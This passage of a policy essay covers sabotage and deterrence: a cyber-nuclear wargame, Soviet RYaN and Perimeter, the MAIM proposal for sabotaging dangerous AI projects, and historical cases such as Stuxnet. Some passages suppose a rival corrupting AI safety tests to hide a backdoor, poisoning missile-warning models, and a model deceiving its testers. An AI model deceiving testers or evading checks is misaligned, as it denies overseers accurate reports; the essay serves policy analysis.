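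Other teams tried to ensure retaliation even if the neighbour disabled their command system. One planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another wanted to disconnect its command system and leave the weapons in an autonomous state. A team with both an exploit and a vulnerability would have let lower commanders retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and would have told the neighbour. The most extreme plan was to announce that every nuclear site, including submarines, had automatic authority to retaliate if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war.

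The evidence for predelegation and automation is weaker than the evidence about nuclear use. Neither option was on the list of sixteen actions, so they appear only where teams wrote them in. The article reports that "many teams" turned to one or the other, but it gives no count and no comparison across the four conditions. It shows that players thought of these measures unprompted, but how often real governments would adopt them is unknown.

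With predelegation, retaliation no longer depends on a few command posts. If the neighbour knows this, it gains less by attacking them, and the vulnerable government has less reason to fire early. But predelegation also makes a mistaken launch more likely, and sabotage meant to prevent a launch could trigger one. A submarine captain who loses contact with headquarters cannot easily tell a cyberattack from a broken transmitter, and the plan that allowed retaliation for an attack on the command system would require a junior commander to decide which it was.

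### How far the results reach

The exploit in the game could block every launch. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have one this powerful unless the rival's command system is highly centralised and has few backups. They chose it because earlier studies had found that cyber operations rarely change behaviour in a crisis. If even this exploit had made no difference, weaker ones probably would not either.

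This choice strengthens one of the main findings, since if even a severe vulnerability did not push teams into firing first, a milder one probably would not. It weakens the other, because the teams with an exploit may have been bold only because it was so powerful. A president whose advisers offered a three-in-ten chance of delaying some launches might not build a war plan around it. The researchers therefore recommend less centralised command networks, which would make an attacker less sure of success.

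The teams also had no live opponent. Each made one move per crisis and got no response, so the game could not show whether an attack on the neighbour's command system would have led to war, or whether a team that put its forces on alert would have stood down when the neighbour did the same. It also did not test undetected penetration, the case that Gartzke and Lindsay fear most. Testing that would require a second team with false confidence in its own weapons.

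More than half of the players were senior professionals, but only 16 per cent called themselves nuclear experts, and 18 per cent were students or at the start of their careers. Seven in ten were American. Both experts and students used the exploit, so inexperience probably doesn't explain all of the boldness. In the online version, 97.5 per cent of players answered questions about the scenario correctly, compared with 73 per cent of people who read it only as a survey, so the players were at least paying attention, though they risked nothing by being wrong.

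The limitation that matters most for AI is that the exploit stopped launch orders but left the neighbour's information intact. No team therefore had to decide whether to believe a warning from software that someone might have poisoned.

### RYaN and Perimeter

During the Cold War, Soviet leaders lived for years with the same fear as the wargame's vulnerable teams. They worried about "decapitation", a surprise strike that would kill them or cut them off before they could retaliate. The KGB's RYaN programme tried to detect preparations for such a strike, and Perimeter was a system for retaliating if one succeeded.

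RYaN's causes are only partly documented. According to Schaefer and colleagues, a KGB research institute began work on new warning methods in 1979, and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev and the KGB chairman Yuri Andropov launched the programme in May 1981. Fischer (1997), in *A Cold War Conundrum*, still called its origins unclear but listed several likely influences: a KGB assessment that the Soviet Union was losing the Cold War, the memory of Hitler's surprise attack in 1941, and secret American probes of Soviet defences.

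The probes are the closest parallel to sabotage, because they showed the Soviet Union that its warning systems could fail. From February 1981, American bombers flew over the North Pole until Soviet radars switched on, and squadrons of aircraft headed straight for Soviet airspace before turning away at the last moment. That August and September, 83 allied ships used radio silence, jamming and false radar signals to slip past Soviet surveillance into the Norwegian Sea. The probes cannot explain why the KGB's research began, because it started before any of them. The early flights may have helped to prompt RYaN's launch. The naval exercise came after the launch, but it may have made the programme seem more urgent.

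Some Soviet leaders were less certain of an attack than RYaN implied. In 1981 Andropov told the head of East Germany's secret police privately that the United States was preparing for war but not willing to start one. In his later commentary for Schaefer's collection, Fischer concludes that Soviet leaders were nervous but far from panic.

The programme's design made false alarms hard to avoid. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records that a KGB general, Lev Shapkin, described the difficulty to East German officials in August 1984. About a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness, so a real attack might produce few of the signs on the KGB's list, while ordinary Western activity could produce many. East German intelligence eventually covered 226 of the signs. If each had a 1 per cent chance (a figure invented for illustration) of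 appearing in a given month for an innocent reason, at least one would appear in about nine months out of ten. The KGB apparently never ranked or weighted the signs, so an officer on duty had no rule for deciding how many meant war.

Soviet engineers designed Perimeter to work even if every warning failed. David Hoffman, who wrote a history of the system, traced it in a Daily Kos interview (2009) to the late 1970s, when NATO was preparing to put Pershing II missiles in Europe and Soviet leaders came to fear a decapitation strike. A radio interview on KPBS (2009) described how it worked. If sensors detected a nuclear strike, the system tried to reach the military leadership. It shut down if it got an answer. Otherwise, it bypassed the usual chain of command and gave a junior officer in a bunker the power to launch. Command missiles would then fly over the country and transmit launch orders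 to the weapons that had survived.

Sources disagree about how much of this was automatic. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* describes Perimeter as automatic or semi-automatic depending on its setting, and The National Interest's *Dead Hand* reports wide disagreement about how autonomous it is and whether it still exists. One insider's account points to a human role. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon, includes notes of a 1993 interview with the missile specialist Viktor Surikov, who said his team had designed a fully automatic trigger with seismic, light and radiation sensors. He said his institute's director and the Communist Party official in charge of military industry approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on a general's advice, and it "was never realized".

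There is no evidence in this record that the alleged CANOPY WING plan of the early 1980s led to either programme. The KGB was already working on warning methods in 1979, and according to Hoffman, the fear behind Perimeter was just as old.

Surikov's interview is also a reason to be cautious about the wargame's finding on restraint. He said that Soviet strategy was basically to strike first, because knowledgeable leaders did not believe their missiles and communications could survive an American attack and respond. Fischer similarly suspects that the real purpose of RYaN's warnings was to let the Soviet Union strike first. Vulnerable teams may hold back during a three-hour game, but states have years to draw up war plans based on their fear of attack. Surikov's account does not overturn the wargame's result, since he was one official speaking from memory after the Soviet collapse, and the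 Soviet Union never carried out such a plan. But it suggests that a state can show restraint in one crisis while making dangerous preparations for the next.

Perimeter was at least more cautious than the team that would have let its commanders retaliate for an attack on the command system alone. Suppose that in some crisis there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that sensors wrongly report a nuclear explosion, and a 1 in 100 chance that communications fail by accident. If the two faults are unrelated, a system that requires both conditions will pass on launch authority by mistake about once in 100,000 such crises, compared with about once in 90 for a system that acts on either. But a saboteur can remove much of that protection by corrupting the sensors and cutting the communications at the same time, which would leave the officer in the bunker as the last safeguard.

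Soviet leaders kept Perimeter secret, which defeats the purpose of a deterrent, as the title of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) suggests. The wargame teams that wanted to announce their own dead hands understood this. Perimeter could still have calmed the leaders who knew about it. If they trusted it to retaliate after their deaths, they could wait when an alarm looked doubtful. RYaN tended to do the opposite, because it was meant to persuade them that an attack was coming before it arrived.

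### Wargames that involve AI

Several later wargames involve AI, either as a player or as an unknown in the rival's forces. CSIS varied how much its players knew about a rival's use of AI. All of them had at least ten years of national security experience. *Human vs. Machine (2024)* compares 107 national security experts with language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a November 2025 game that tested whether an AI opponent could behave like a credible state against NATO defence attachés in an Arctic scenario. None of these games tests what people do when they suspect that a rival has tampered with their own AI.

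*Maritime Crisis Stability War Game, 2021-2023*, Schneider's follow-up to the 580-player game, comes closer to the case of AI sabotage. It tested how the structure of warning networks and cyber vulnerabilities in nuclear platforms affect stability, and gave players two moves instead of one. It did not examine the judgement of an AI model.

The restraint in the 580-player game may not carry over to a poisoned missile-warning model. Some players held back because they thought their weapons might not fire. If A corrupts the model that B uses, B's weapons still work and only its information is wrong. B's officers might distrust every alarm and wait if they know about the tampering, but otherwise they have no such reason to wait. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* also warns that decision support systems can make their users complacent.

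Researchers could separate these cases by running a game in which every team sees the same alarm but only some are told that the software might be compromised. They could also measure predelegation properly by including it in the list of actions players can take. Until someone runs such a game, the best experimental evidence on sabotage and nuclear crises comes from players who knew exactly what the rival could do to them, whereas a government with a poisoned model would not have that knowledge.

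## Whether threats of sabotage can hold back dangerous AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which a state that tries to dominate others through AI must expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They hope vulnerability will make governments that build frontier AI more cautious, as it did some teams in the 580-player wargame. If the threat works, nobody rushes to build the most dangerous systems and no sabotage is needed. If it fails, it may start a war, or leave a damaged project running in secret with less time for safety work.

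### Two reasons to stop a rival

The argument is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at nearly every intellectual task. Most frontier AI companies plan to have AI systems take over AI research, so that each generation designs a better one. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this an intelligence recursion. They think it could turn a short lead into overwhelming military superiority, perhaps enough to neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons. It could also leave nobody in control, because people would barely supervise the AI systems designing their successors.

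Suppose State B starts a recursion. If B keeps control of the result, State A faces a rival that can dictate to it. If B loses control, A is in the same danger as everyone else. A has a reason to stop the project either way, so it doesn't need to know which will happen. If B would lose control, neutral State C and B's own citizens also have an interest in A stopping the project. The best argument that sabotage could make everyone safer is that B's government is risking the lives of people who have no say, and A may be the only state able to stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja add that even B's allies would have cause for alarm, and they regard the threat of sabotage as self-defence.

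They also argue that A could carry out the threat, because frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in conspicuous data centres, most AI companies have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. A could begin with spying and covert tampering, then escalate to overt cyberattacks and missile strikes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* lists further options, including hiring criminals to cut a data centre's cables, assassinating leading researchers, and setting off a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere to burn out electronics across a continent. Delaney thinks a state would be much less likely to use the more extreme options.

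If B expects such an attack, it may decide not to start the recursion. If A expects the same from B, it holds back too, producing a stalemate. Under MAIM, states threaten to disable a project before it succeeds, rather than to punish an attack after it happens, as in nuclear deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore say A does not need weapons that can survive a first strike, and B does not need to know who sabotaged it. They want the stalemate to last only some years, until states can agree on a more stable, verifiable arrangement.

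Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has estimated the probability of each step in the argument, with the United States in the lead and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that China will delay the American project by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three happening is therefore about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they illustrate how an outcome can be unlikely even when each step leading to it is fairly likely.

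Critics doubt the premise that one state could get so far ahead. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a state might need a very large lead to dominate its rivals, who could catch up by stealing the leader's models. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung report that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. But they warn that even a groundless fear of a first strike could make governments quick to fire in a crisis.

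### How to keep the threats from escalating

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose that states threatening sabotage say in advance which AI activities they consider intolerable, respond to violations in steps, and keep talking throughout, so that the targeted state can tell a warning from the start of a war. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. States would avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals think they are preparing a bid for power, and would eventually let one another verify what the data centres are doing.

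Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write that these measures require states to be able to detect and stop a dangerous project within its breakout time, the time it needs to advance secretly from permitted AI to dangerous AI. If one state needs two months to discover a rival's project and one month to disable it, the rival's breakout must take longer than three months.

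Governments could meet the condition by watching each other more closely, as they did under the Treaty on Open Skies, which allowed reconnaissance flights over one another's territory. They could also lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres and chip factories, as naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. But Barnett and Scher warn that once AI systems can do AI research, a breakout may take very little time even with few chips. States might then have to delete their best models and go back to weaker ones, and it would be hard to prove that no copy remained.

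### What a rival can see

The regime depends on each side knowing roughly how advanced the other's AI is. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that either side could know this. Intelligence agencies can count chips and data centres, but progress also comes from better algorithms, which satellites can't detect. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, needed much less money and infrastructure than comparable American models, and senior officials in Washington said it surprised them. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, and the work is spread over many laboratories and sites.

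Arnold describes two ways to misjudge a rival's AI project. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and prompt an attack on a harmless project. Or they might miss a new design and do nothing until it was too late. A spy who can measure B's progress can usually steal B's methods too, so B will find it hard to accept closer surveillance as a contribution to stability.

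Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM. They add that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to notice it. The first reply is only partly convincing. Governments would misread each other in any race, but a government that has promised to attack at a certain point has less room to wait for better information. The second reply depends on those projections being right. If a recursion took weeks, as David Abecassis, another critic, thinks possible, A would have to set its limit much earlier and would threaten far more ordinary research.

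### Where to draw the line

AI improves gradually, without an event as clear as a missile launch. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney expect a leading state to use salami tactics, taking steps so small that none of them justifies an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND, an American research organisation, expects superintelligence to emerge from many small advances, earlier in some fields than in others. If he is right, no single moment will give one country total dominance or call for sabotage.

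Hendrycks and Khoja draw a line at the recursion itself, in which a huge fleet of AI systems engineers its successors without people. They add that a threat can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that they might respond with nuclear weapons to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and nobody has taken down the American power grid. Delaney gives the example of NATO, which has not defined exactly what a stray Russian jet or drone would have to do to be shot down. Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that nobody would ever shoot one down.

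These examples show that vague threats can discourage extreme acts. The start of a recursion is harder to identify, because laboratories will probably hand research over to AI gradually. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the early stages may already be under way, because AI coding agents now contribute so much to AI engineering. A would have to decide how many human researchers B could remove before the project counted as fully autonomous, and B could always stay below that threshold by keeping a few on the payroll.

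The power-grid example is also an argument against MAIM. If the risk of nuclear retaliation deters China from attacking American power stations, it should deter China from attacking an American data centre too.

### What a failed project costs

Even a credible threat of sabotage may fail to deter a state. In a commentary that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller point out that a state loses its project whether it stops work itself or its rivals destroy it. The threatened state may therefore see little to lose by going ahead.

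Suppose, for illustration, that success is worth 100 to B, that A's sabotage works nine times in ten, and that B gets nothing for stopping. Going ahead is then worth 10 on average, minus what B spends on the attempt, so B will stop only if the attempt costs more than 10. The risk of losing billions of dollars might deter a government that was already hesitating, but it would hardly deter one that expected to fall under A's power if it stopped.

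The threat is much stronger if B gains something by stopping, such as A's agreement to stop too. Delaney thinks that if China were worried enough to attack American projects, it would probably also limit its own in return for an American slowdown. In that case, sabotage works mainly as pressure for a deal. Hendrycks and Khoja have a similar view, since they doubt wary rivals would accept a voluntary halt without some means of detecting and stopping violations.

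Sabotage may also delay a project only briefly. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere. Barnett and Scher suggest that A may run out of methods as it uses them and B repairs each weakness. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to stop B to be useful. B must spend heavily on protection, which leaves less for research, and if it continues despite repeated warnings, other states will know more about its intentions. This would help A decide what to do next, but one option would be a more violent attack.

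### Hardened and dispersed projects

B could put its computers underground or divide the training among many smaller sites. Hendrycks and Khoja think this would be slow and expensive, because large data centres give off too much heat to bury easily. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common view that AI companies have reached only the second or third of five security levels. The fifth level can withstand the best-funded operations of a major state. Reaching the fourth or fifth would take more than a few months of quick fixes.

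The two camps disagree about whether a well-protected project is dangerous. Hendrycks and Khoja think that a hidden, heavily defended race would cause panic. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend its AI systems, and to promise not to attack China's. He argues that the Cold War stayed peaceful because neither side could win by striking first, and that a regime built on the threat to strike first reverses that logic. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends making American AI more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it down.

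Mazarr's comparison holds if the danger is a war between two states that both control their AI. A protected data centre, like a hidden missile submarine, gives the enemy less reason to attack early. Protection does not help if one state is about to lose control of its own model, because its defences then keep out the only people who might have stopped it. Resilience and MAIM address different dangers, and a government may not know which one it faces.

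People who work in AI security mostly want to prevent sabotage. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and civil society, who ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging important AI systems as the most important measure they considered. Two of the paper's authors co-founded a company that could profit from stronger security standards, though the ranking came from the participants. Under MAIM, the same people would be expected to leave their rivals a way in. Barnett and Scher add that security would have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough to let in a rival government, which no engineer could guarantee.

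### Whether the threats lead to war

Sabotage can go wrong even if a country chooses its target well. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They think Chinese leaders may prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. If so, China will not attack, and its threat is empty. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. He and his colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each side studied the other's research with near paranoia.

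Arnold explains how this could happen. B expects A to attack if A thinks it is close to superintelligence, so B considers attacking first. A can follow the same reasoning, which gives it a motive to attack even sooner.

Under MAIM, both states could sabotage each other. In the 580-player wargame, nearly all the teams in that position used their exploit once the neighbour had invaded. The result is weak evidence of how often states would attack in peacetime, but it suggests that a vulnerable state that could also strike would not be as restrained as the teams that were only vulnerable.

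Hendrycks and Khoja think refusing to plan for sabotage would be more dangerous than planning for it. They think a state with no hope of disrupting a rival's project or stealing its models, such as Russia, might choose open war, and covert sabotage would give it a less violent option. Delaney suggests that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should leave AI projects slightly short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that a frightened rival would try hacking before missile strikes.

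Delaney also explains why people who agree on the facts may still disagree about MAIM. Someone who thinks a nuclear war would ruin humanity's long-term future will prioritize avoiding escalation. Someone who is nearly certain that developers cannot make superintelligence safe without a long pause may accept even some missile strikes to get that pause.

### Sabotage in models of an AI race

Several researchers have modelled these arguments as games in which each state picks its best option given what the other might do. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) begins with a game in which the United States and China each make a single choice. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the expected outcome is that they sabotage each other. MAIM's supporters, by contrast, expect the threat of sabotage to be enough to hold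 back dangerous projects. The rivalry worsens when Root adds decisive weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes, but cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers the two countries share, such as misuse and misaligned AI.

*Against racing to AGI* gives the threat a more hopeful role. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their argument with payoffs on an arbitrary scale. Two states that both hold back get 3 each, and two that both race get 1 each. A state that races while its rival holds back initially gets 4, which tempts it to race. They then lower this payoff to 3, partly because rivals could sabotage or steal from the leader, so racing against a restrained rival brings no gain over holding back. But a state whose rival races still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The threat of sabotage therefore makes restraint easier only for a state that expects its rival to hold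 back.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the race with a nuclear standoff. A nuclear state gains from a first strike only if the prize is worth more than

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / π,

where π is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the cost of retaliation and *I* is a cost the attacker pays either way. With *I* = 10, *D* = 1,000 and π = 0.5, the prize must be worth more than 1,020. If *D* doubles, the figure rises to 2,020, so a more terrible war is harder to start. In the paper's AI race, the size of the disaster makes no difference, because a state that waits is just as exposed to its rival's AI as a state that goes ahead. Sabotage could change this, since a state that can disable the rival's project has a way to wait safely. That is an inference from the model, and it ignores what the rival would do in return.

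*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adds the problem of trust. A leading state signals that it will not abuse its future power, and its rival, which cannot see the leading state's intentions, decides whether to start a preventive conflict. The rival may therefore attack a well-meaning state because it does not believe the signal. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, but he doubts that any promise made beforehand would bind a country that no longer had to fear anyone.

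### AI-assisted hacking

AI has made the lower steps of the escalation ladder easier to take. Attackers can use it to find software flaws and run more attacks at once, as Gekker and colleagues note, and defenders can use it to write safer code and check large systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that nobody knows which side will gain more in the end. They expect the answer to matter most between great powers, whose resources are otherwise fairly similar.

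If attackers gain more, MAIM's threat becomes more credible, but more people can also carry it out. A smaller state or a criminal group could damage a frontier project without joining any talks about red lines. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on knowing who attacked, because B loses its project either way. That is a fair point about deterrence, but B has to aim any retaliation at somebody and may choose the wrong country.

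The leading project may also have the best hacking tools. Mazarr argues that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals strike could prevent them from striking. Rivals could therefore become less able to sabotage the project as it becomes more dangerous. This gives them a reason to act early, when they know least about it.

### Whether a sabotaged project becomes less careful

Most writers on MAIM ask whether sabotage would stop B's project. They say much less about how B would run a project that survived.

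Hendrycks and Khoja are an exception, arguing that if A aims its threats at especially risky methods, such as a recursion, B will turn to safer ones. For this to work, A must be able to recognise the risky methods from outside and must leave careful projects alone. But A has a motive to attack careful projects too, because it fears a B that keeps control of superintelligence as well as a B that loses it. If A attacks whichever project is ahead, B gains no protection by being careful.

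An attack would probably lead B to guard its project against thieves and intruders, which could improve its control of the model. Tamper-resistant hardware that stops a spy from copying the weights may also stop the model from copying itself to another computer. Strict limits on what AI agents can do help against both hackers and misbehaving agents. But B might also turn away outside testers, dismiss foreign researchers and move engineers from safety work to network defence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that fierce competition pushes people and AI systems towards building capabilities and "directly fending off adversaries", and away from safety research. They are writing about races in general, but an attack would plausibly create the same pressure.

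Secrecy is the effect that critics discuss most. Arnold expects rivals under MAIM to be extremely secretive and to spread false information that makes their progress look slower than it is. Mazarr endorses a ChatGPT summary of his views that lists secrecy among the likely results of threatening to disrupt AI projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that secrecy prevents the public from holding developers to account.

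Two economic models support the claim that secrecy leads to recklessness. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that decide how fast to improve their AI while safety knowledge grows at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both risk a common disaster, and the risk grows with the gap. The firms can race or pace themselves, but pacing is harder to sustain if each can hide a new capability for some time before releasing it. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the outcome depends on how quickly firms can observe each other and on whether each believes the other is rational. Firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster strikes, while two rational firms with a lot of trust are very unlikely to race forever. Neither model includes sabotage, so the claim that sabotage leads to secrecy still rests on arguments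 like Arnold's.

Delaying B could help or hurt safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of models. By the same logic, sabotage that slowed B's progress but spared its safety research would give its safety researchers more time. But wrecking a data centre stops the safety research too, and B may then try to make up the lost months.

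Suppose B expects A to finish in 18 months and has planned 12 months of training followed by six of safety testing. If an attack delays B by four months, B can either cut testing to two months or finish after A. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this temptation with two states that each choose to race or pause. A state in the lead has room to pause, while one that has fallen behind is tempted to cut corners. The paper deals with any kind of lag, so it is an inference, though a fairly direct one, that sabotage could make a careful leader careless by putting it behind.

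A could also corrupt the safety tests. If its agents altered test questions or scores to hide a backdoor, they might also hide dangerous behaviour they had not caused and did not know about. The experiments on emergent misalignment showed that even a narrow fault can make a model misbehave broadly. An engineer in B who caught the model deceiving its testers could wrongly blame foreign tampering, delete some suspicious data and carry on.

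These effects on testing are inferred, and distrust could also make B more cautious. Delaney notes that a backdoor, or just a claim to have planted one, could keep a government from using its own models for sensitive military work. B would then know less about its model but might also give it less power. Whether it did would depend largely on whether B's leaders thought they could wait without too much risk.

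### When sabotage would lower the risk

A simple calculation shows how much carelessness it would take to cancel the benefit. Let *m* be the chance that B completes its project and *a* the chance of catastrophe if it does. Without sabotage, the risk is *m* × *a*. With sabotage, there is a chance *e* that the conflict itself escalates to catastrophe. If it does not, B completes the project with a new chance *m*′ and a new risk *a*′. The total is then

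*e* + (1 − *e*) × *m*′ × *a*′.

The figures below are invented.

| Case | Chance B finishes | Risk if B finishes | Chance of catastrophic escalation | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 0.8 | 0.10 | none | 8.0% |
| Sabotage, B slightly less careful | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 6.9% |
| Sabotage, B much less careful | 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 9.9% |
| Sabotage, B turns to safer methods | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 5.0% |

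With these figures, sabotage lowers the total risk as long as *a*′ stays below about 0.14. So B's project could become 40 per cent more dangerous before the sabotage did more harm than good.

That margin depends on sabotage working well and seldom escalating. If A reduces B's chance of finishing only to 0.7, the break-even value of *a*′ falls to about 0.10, so almost any loss of care makes things worse. The same happens if A reduces it to 0.5 but the chance of escalation is 3 per cent. If the chance of escalation is 8 per cent or more, sabotage cannot lower the risk however careful B becomes.

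The formula leaves out the risk from A's own project. If the attack makes A 20 percentage points more likely to build superintelligence, and A's project is as risky as B's was, this adds about two percentage points to the total. That is more than the reduction from sabotage in the second row of the table. Hendrycks and his co-authors would reply that MAIM is mutual, so B's threats hold A back as well. But this is true only while both sides can still sabotage each other. If A cripples B and then races ahead, it may replace B's dangerous project with its own.

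The formula also counts a delay as useful only if B never finishes. A project that finishes five years late may be much safer if researchers have used the time to learn how to control such systems, which is the main hope of people who favour a slowdown. But Barnett and Scher warn that rivals might still rush towards superintelligence for economic reasons, even if they stopped seeking dominance over each other.

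A's planners could estimate *m*′ from the damage they expected to do. They would have much less evidence for estimating *a*′, because they would need to know how B tested its model after the attack, and the attack would give B a strong reason to hide its testing.

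## What earlier sabotage did, and how its victims responded

Governments rarely reveal how they ran a project after a rival damaged it. But some evidence exists for older operations against factories, machines and scientific software, because former officials have described them, inspectors have counted broken equipment and researchers have analyzed the malware. The best-known operations delayed their victims and made them trust their tools less, but none led the victim to start a war. Iran, which has the longest record as a victim, kept enriching uranium, and Israel and the United States eventually bombed its plants.

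### Doctored technology for the Soviet Union

In 1970 the KGB set up a directorate to steal Western technology for the Soviet military, using a network of officers known as Line X. *Farewell Dossier* (Oleson, 2024) describes how Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB engineer who evaluated the stolen material in Moscow, began passing documents in the spring of 1981 to French counter-intelligence, which called him Farewell. His roughly 4,000 pages showed what the KGB had taken and what it still wanted, and France shared them with the United States that summer.

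In January 1982 Gus Weiss, an economist on President Reagan's National Security Council staff, proposed using the KGB's shopping list against it by letting Line X steal goods that the CIA and American companies had secretly altered. Reagan approved. The goods included defective turbines, flawed designs for stealth aircraft, a space shuttle design that NASA had rejected, and computer chips made to pass Soviet tests and fail later. Weiss expected the plan to work even if the Soviets discovered it, because they would have to keep retesting whatever they stole. Conti hopes that poisoning military AI would spread the same kind of distrust.

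The most famous result, an explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline, may never have happened. In a 2004 memoir, Thomas Reed, who had worked with Weiss at the White House, wrote that the CIA altered control software the KGB was stealing for the pipeline. By his account, the software ran the pumps and valves properly for four or five months and then raised the pressure so far that the welds blew apart, where the planners had expected only leaks. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* quotes Reed's description of "the most monumental non-nuclear explosion and fire ever seen from space", and his statement that it hurt nobody.

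Reed added that the explosion alarmed NORAD, which feared either a missile launch from a place with no known rockets or a small nuclear detonation. The US Air Force's intelligence chief put the blast at three kilotons, but satellites designed to detect nuclear explosions had picked up no electromagnetic pulse. Weiss then told his colleagues not to worry. CIA director William Casey had kept the operation from Congress and from White House officials who favoured better relations with Moscow. If Reed is right, American sabotage set off an alarm in America's own warning system, and secrecy kept most of the people who saw the alarm from knowing its cause.

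The doctored goods are fairly well documented, since Weiss described the programme in a CIA journal in 1996, but the explosion is not. Reed was on the National Security Council staff at the time and said the CIA had approved the details he published, but the US government has released nothing that confirms them. Oleson quotes the political scientist Thomas Rid, who found no media reports of the blast from 1982, although the press did report other Soviet pipeline accidents. A former KGB official has denied the story. An anonymous source instead blamed a Soviet engineer who kept raising the pressure in a leaking pipe until a passing train ignited the gas.

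The dates are also a problem. Accounts place the explosion anywhere from April to the end of October 1982. Weiss made his proposal in January, and the software supposedly ran normally for at least four months. Even if the CIA had delivered it in February, the pipeline could not have exploded before June. That rules out April, and Reed's own date, the summer, would have required a very quick delivery. The story of the NORAD alarm plausibly illustrates how sabotage could cause a nuclear false alarm, but it is poor evidence that sabotage ever has, because it depends on the same witness.

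Reed wrote that the Soviets eventually understood that some of their stolen technology was bogus but could not tell which. The columnist William Safire, who knew Weiss, claimed that this stopped or delayed the work of thousands of technicians and scientists. Both men admired the operation, and neither offered a way to measure the delay. Oleson records no comparable sabotage by the KGB in response. The KGB looked for the person responsible and planned a disinformation campaign to protect its reputation, and Western governments expelled about 200 of its Line X officers. France, an American ally that had supplied the secret, was angry at the risk to its source and its gas supply. Oleson takes much of this aftermath from an online documentary, so the details are uncertain.

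### Stuxnet's two attacks on Natanz

Oleson also cites a report that the CIA infiltrated a Pakistani smuggling network around 2000 and slipped doctored parts into nuclear shipments for Iran and Libya. The Stuxnet malware reached Iran's machines through their software. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests* reports that the United States and Israel created Stuxnet, and that a Dutch agent secretly installed it in Iran in the autumn of 2007. Stuxnet targeted the plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges enrich uranium gas.

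Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, reconstructed the Stuxnet operation from the code and photographs of the plant's control room. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that Stuxnet contained two separate attacks.

| | Pressure attack, by 2007 | Speed attack, from 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers affected | Those that protected groups of centrifuges from breakdowns | Those that set the speed of the rotors |
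| Effect | Closed valves, so that gas built up and strained the rotors | Ordered 84,600 revolutions a minute in place of 63,000 for 15 minutes; about a month later, ordered a near stop and a return to full speed |
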